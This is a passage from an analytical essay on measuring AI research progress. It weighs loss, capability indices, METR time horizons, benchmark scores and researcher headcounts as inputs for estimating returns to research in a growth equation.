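Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but its index is lower than that of o1 or o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

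Loss leaves out too much to serve as a measure of all AI research. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Judged by loss, OpenAI's researchers would seem to have achieved very little in the years when they developed models that reason through problems step by step. The cancer survival data had a similar gap, since they reflected almost none of the benefit of research that stopped people from getting the disease.

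For pretraining research alone, loss is a better candidate, but measuring its proportional improvement requires knowing the lowest loss any model could reach. No one knows this minimum, since some of the text is unpredictable. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 16% of the loss that research can remove if the minimum is zero, but 48% if the minimum is 0.6, because the removable part then falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The growth equation would give a very different β in each case. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown minimum among four problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges, along with the difficulty of comparing companies.

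Small technical changes can also shift the loss by as much as the trend does. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and loss is averaged per token. If a new system splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss of a model that predicts the text equally well rises from 0.91 to 1.01. That is more than the first line falls in four years. OpenAI changed its token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. If they don't, they understate the progress made after GPT-4. The test text is also a fairly small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but the sample is too narrow to rule it out.

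A company can avoid the problem of the unknown floor by converting loss into compute. As in Davidson's method, it finds how much compute its old algorithms would have needed to reach the new loss, then divides that by the compute its new algorithms used. This ratio measures training efficiency and serves as the output series. The link between training efficiency and research effort is still uncertain, because no one knows how much more research a model can do when its pretraining improves by a given amount.

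### Capability indices and the length of tasks

An index of overall capability includes the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Anthropic uses a similar index internally.

An index of this kind, like a chess rating, has no natural zero. A rise from 127 to 149 is a 17% increase. If the designers had subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would have scored 27 and 49, an 81% increase. The growth equation requires a series with meaningful percentages, so someone must first decide how much efficiency or research ability a point represents.

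The assumed efficiency gain per index point can determine the forecast. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 147 in April 2025 to about 159 in March 2026, or 13 points a year. For simplicity, this example assumes that all of the gain came from software research and that research effort doubled each year. If each point represents a 10% gain in efficiency, efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year and r is 1.8; at 5%, it grew 1.9-fold and r is 0.9. The index provides no basis for choosing between 5% and 10%.

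An index is more useful for measuring whether progress has changed speed, because that comparison doesn't need a zero point. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also compared several kinds of trend and found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best on three of four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

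A change in the best score can still mislead, because different companies hold the lead at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's progress accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025. This later acceleration may just be due to Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If so, it is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, although many people credit it to AI's help.

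The choice of models also affects the apparent trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index using different selections of models, such as only public models or only the largest ones. Depending on the selection, the recent data look more like a single jump or more like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. A jump could come from one larger model, whereas one would expect a lasting increase if AI were making research faster. Estimates for cotton and heart disease similarly depended on start and end dates, even though those series covered decades instead of a few years.

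Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, even though AI was taking over some parts of it. This is good evidence against a rapid feedback loop at Google up to that point, but it doesn't show that r is below 1, because progress in chips didn't accelerate either, even though r for chips was 5.

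About a month later, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that the company credited Gemini's advances partly to AI improving itself. The two accounts are compatible if AI's help offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred.

The length of tasks that AI can complete has a more natural unit. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, the time horizon, has a true zero, so tenfold growth means that models succeed half the time on tasks ten times as long. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon now grows about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024.

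If research effort doubled each year in both periods, r would have jumped from 1.6 to 3.3. The returns to research probably didn't double so suddenly. More likely, companies began using much more compute for reinforcement learning, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of their compute. This confounder changed during the period, and confounders of that kind distort an estimate of β the most. Epoch AI, using a different starting date, estimates an acceleration of only 40%.

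No one knows how research effort depends on the time horizon either. Going from one-minute to ten-minute tasks may save researchers little, because they still have to plan and check everything, while going from one-week to ten-week tasks might remove the need for a human on most projects. If so, the exponent m would change as AI improves, and even a perfect estimate of r from past data wouldn't be enough to determine the forecast.

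### Benchmark scores and training on the test

Raw benchmark scores are the easiest series to find, but they are the worst to use in the growth equation because they can't go above 100%. Suppose a model starts with a score of 50% and researchers halve its error rate every year. Its score rises to 75%, 87.5%, 93.8% and 96.9%. If research effort is constant, research productivity falls eightfold between the first year and the fourth when output is measured as points gained, but stays the same when output is measured as the percentage fall in errors. Crop yields had a ceiling too, but farmers usually took decades to get near it, whereas a benchmark can run out of difficult questions within a year or two. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

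A model can score higher without being more capable if it saw the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Screening biases cancer survival rates in a similar way, and each bias adds to measured progress only while the practice causing it is spreading. Once every company trains heavily on material that resembles the tests, the extra gain stops, and research productivity may appear to fall although the research has not changed.

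Some of the newer text collections that Patel and Han tested use a classifier to predict which documents will improve a model's performance. If developers judge performance mainly by benchmarks, the classifier will favor text that helps with benchmarks. Some of the 12-fold gain from data could then reflect a better match to the benchmarks.

AI researchers can write new questions after training has finished and give them to old and new models on the same day. Cancer researchers have no such remedy, because they can't go back and diagnose the patients of 1975 with modern scanners. But unlike doctors, who don't order mammograms to improve survival statistics, AI companies have a commercial reason to want high scores.

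An agreement to limit improvements in loss could give developers the opposite incentive. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan warned that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. He also expected such a limit to push companies toward more reinforcement learning. After such an agreement, slower improvement in published losses would be weak evidence that research had become less productive.

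### Counting researchers when AI does the research

Estimates of r also need a measure of research effort. The usual measure, staff size, becomes misleading once AI agents do much of the research, which is the period forecasters care most about. Suppose a company's software efficiency triples every year while its staff grows by 50% a year. Dividing the continuously compounded growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an r of 2.7. But if AI agents also do a growing share of the work, so that total research effort rises 2.5-fold a year, r is only 1.2.

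A headcount misses the work done by AI, so it understates the growth of research and makes r too high. Counts of papers may have overstated that growth for cancer and heart disease, making r too low. Counting lines of code or experiments would also overstate it, because AI makes both easy to produce.

Dividing spending by the wage of skilled workers, as Bloom and colleagues did, doesn't accurately measure research effort that includes AI labor either. This method works when money mostly buys human labor or things whose prices are fairly stable. If an AI agent completes for $10 a task that would cost $1,000 in salary, dividing the $10 by a human wage counts only 1% of the work. The price of AI labor also falls quickly, so a fixed budget buys more of it every year.

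A better measure would be the time skilled people would need to do the same research without AI. This can still overstate output, because when experiments take little effort to set up, researchers run many that no one would have paid a person to do, and these are worth less than the human time they would have required. A company could reduce the error by counting in full only the tasks it would still have done if it had to pay people to do them. It would also have to record the compute used for experiments separately, because a thousand additional AI researchers contribute little if there are too few chips to run their experiments.
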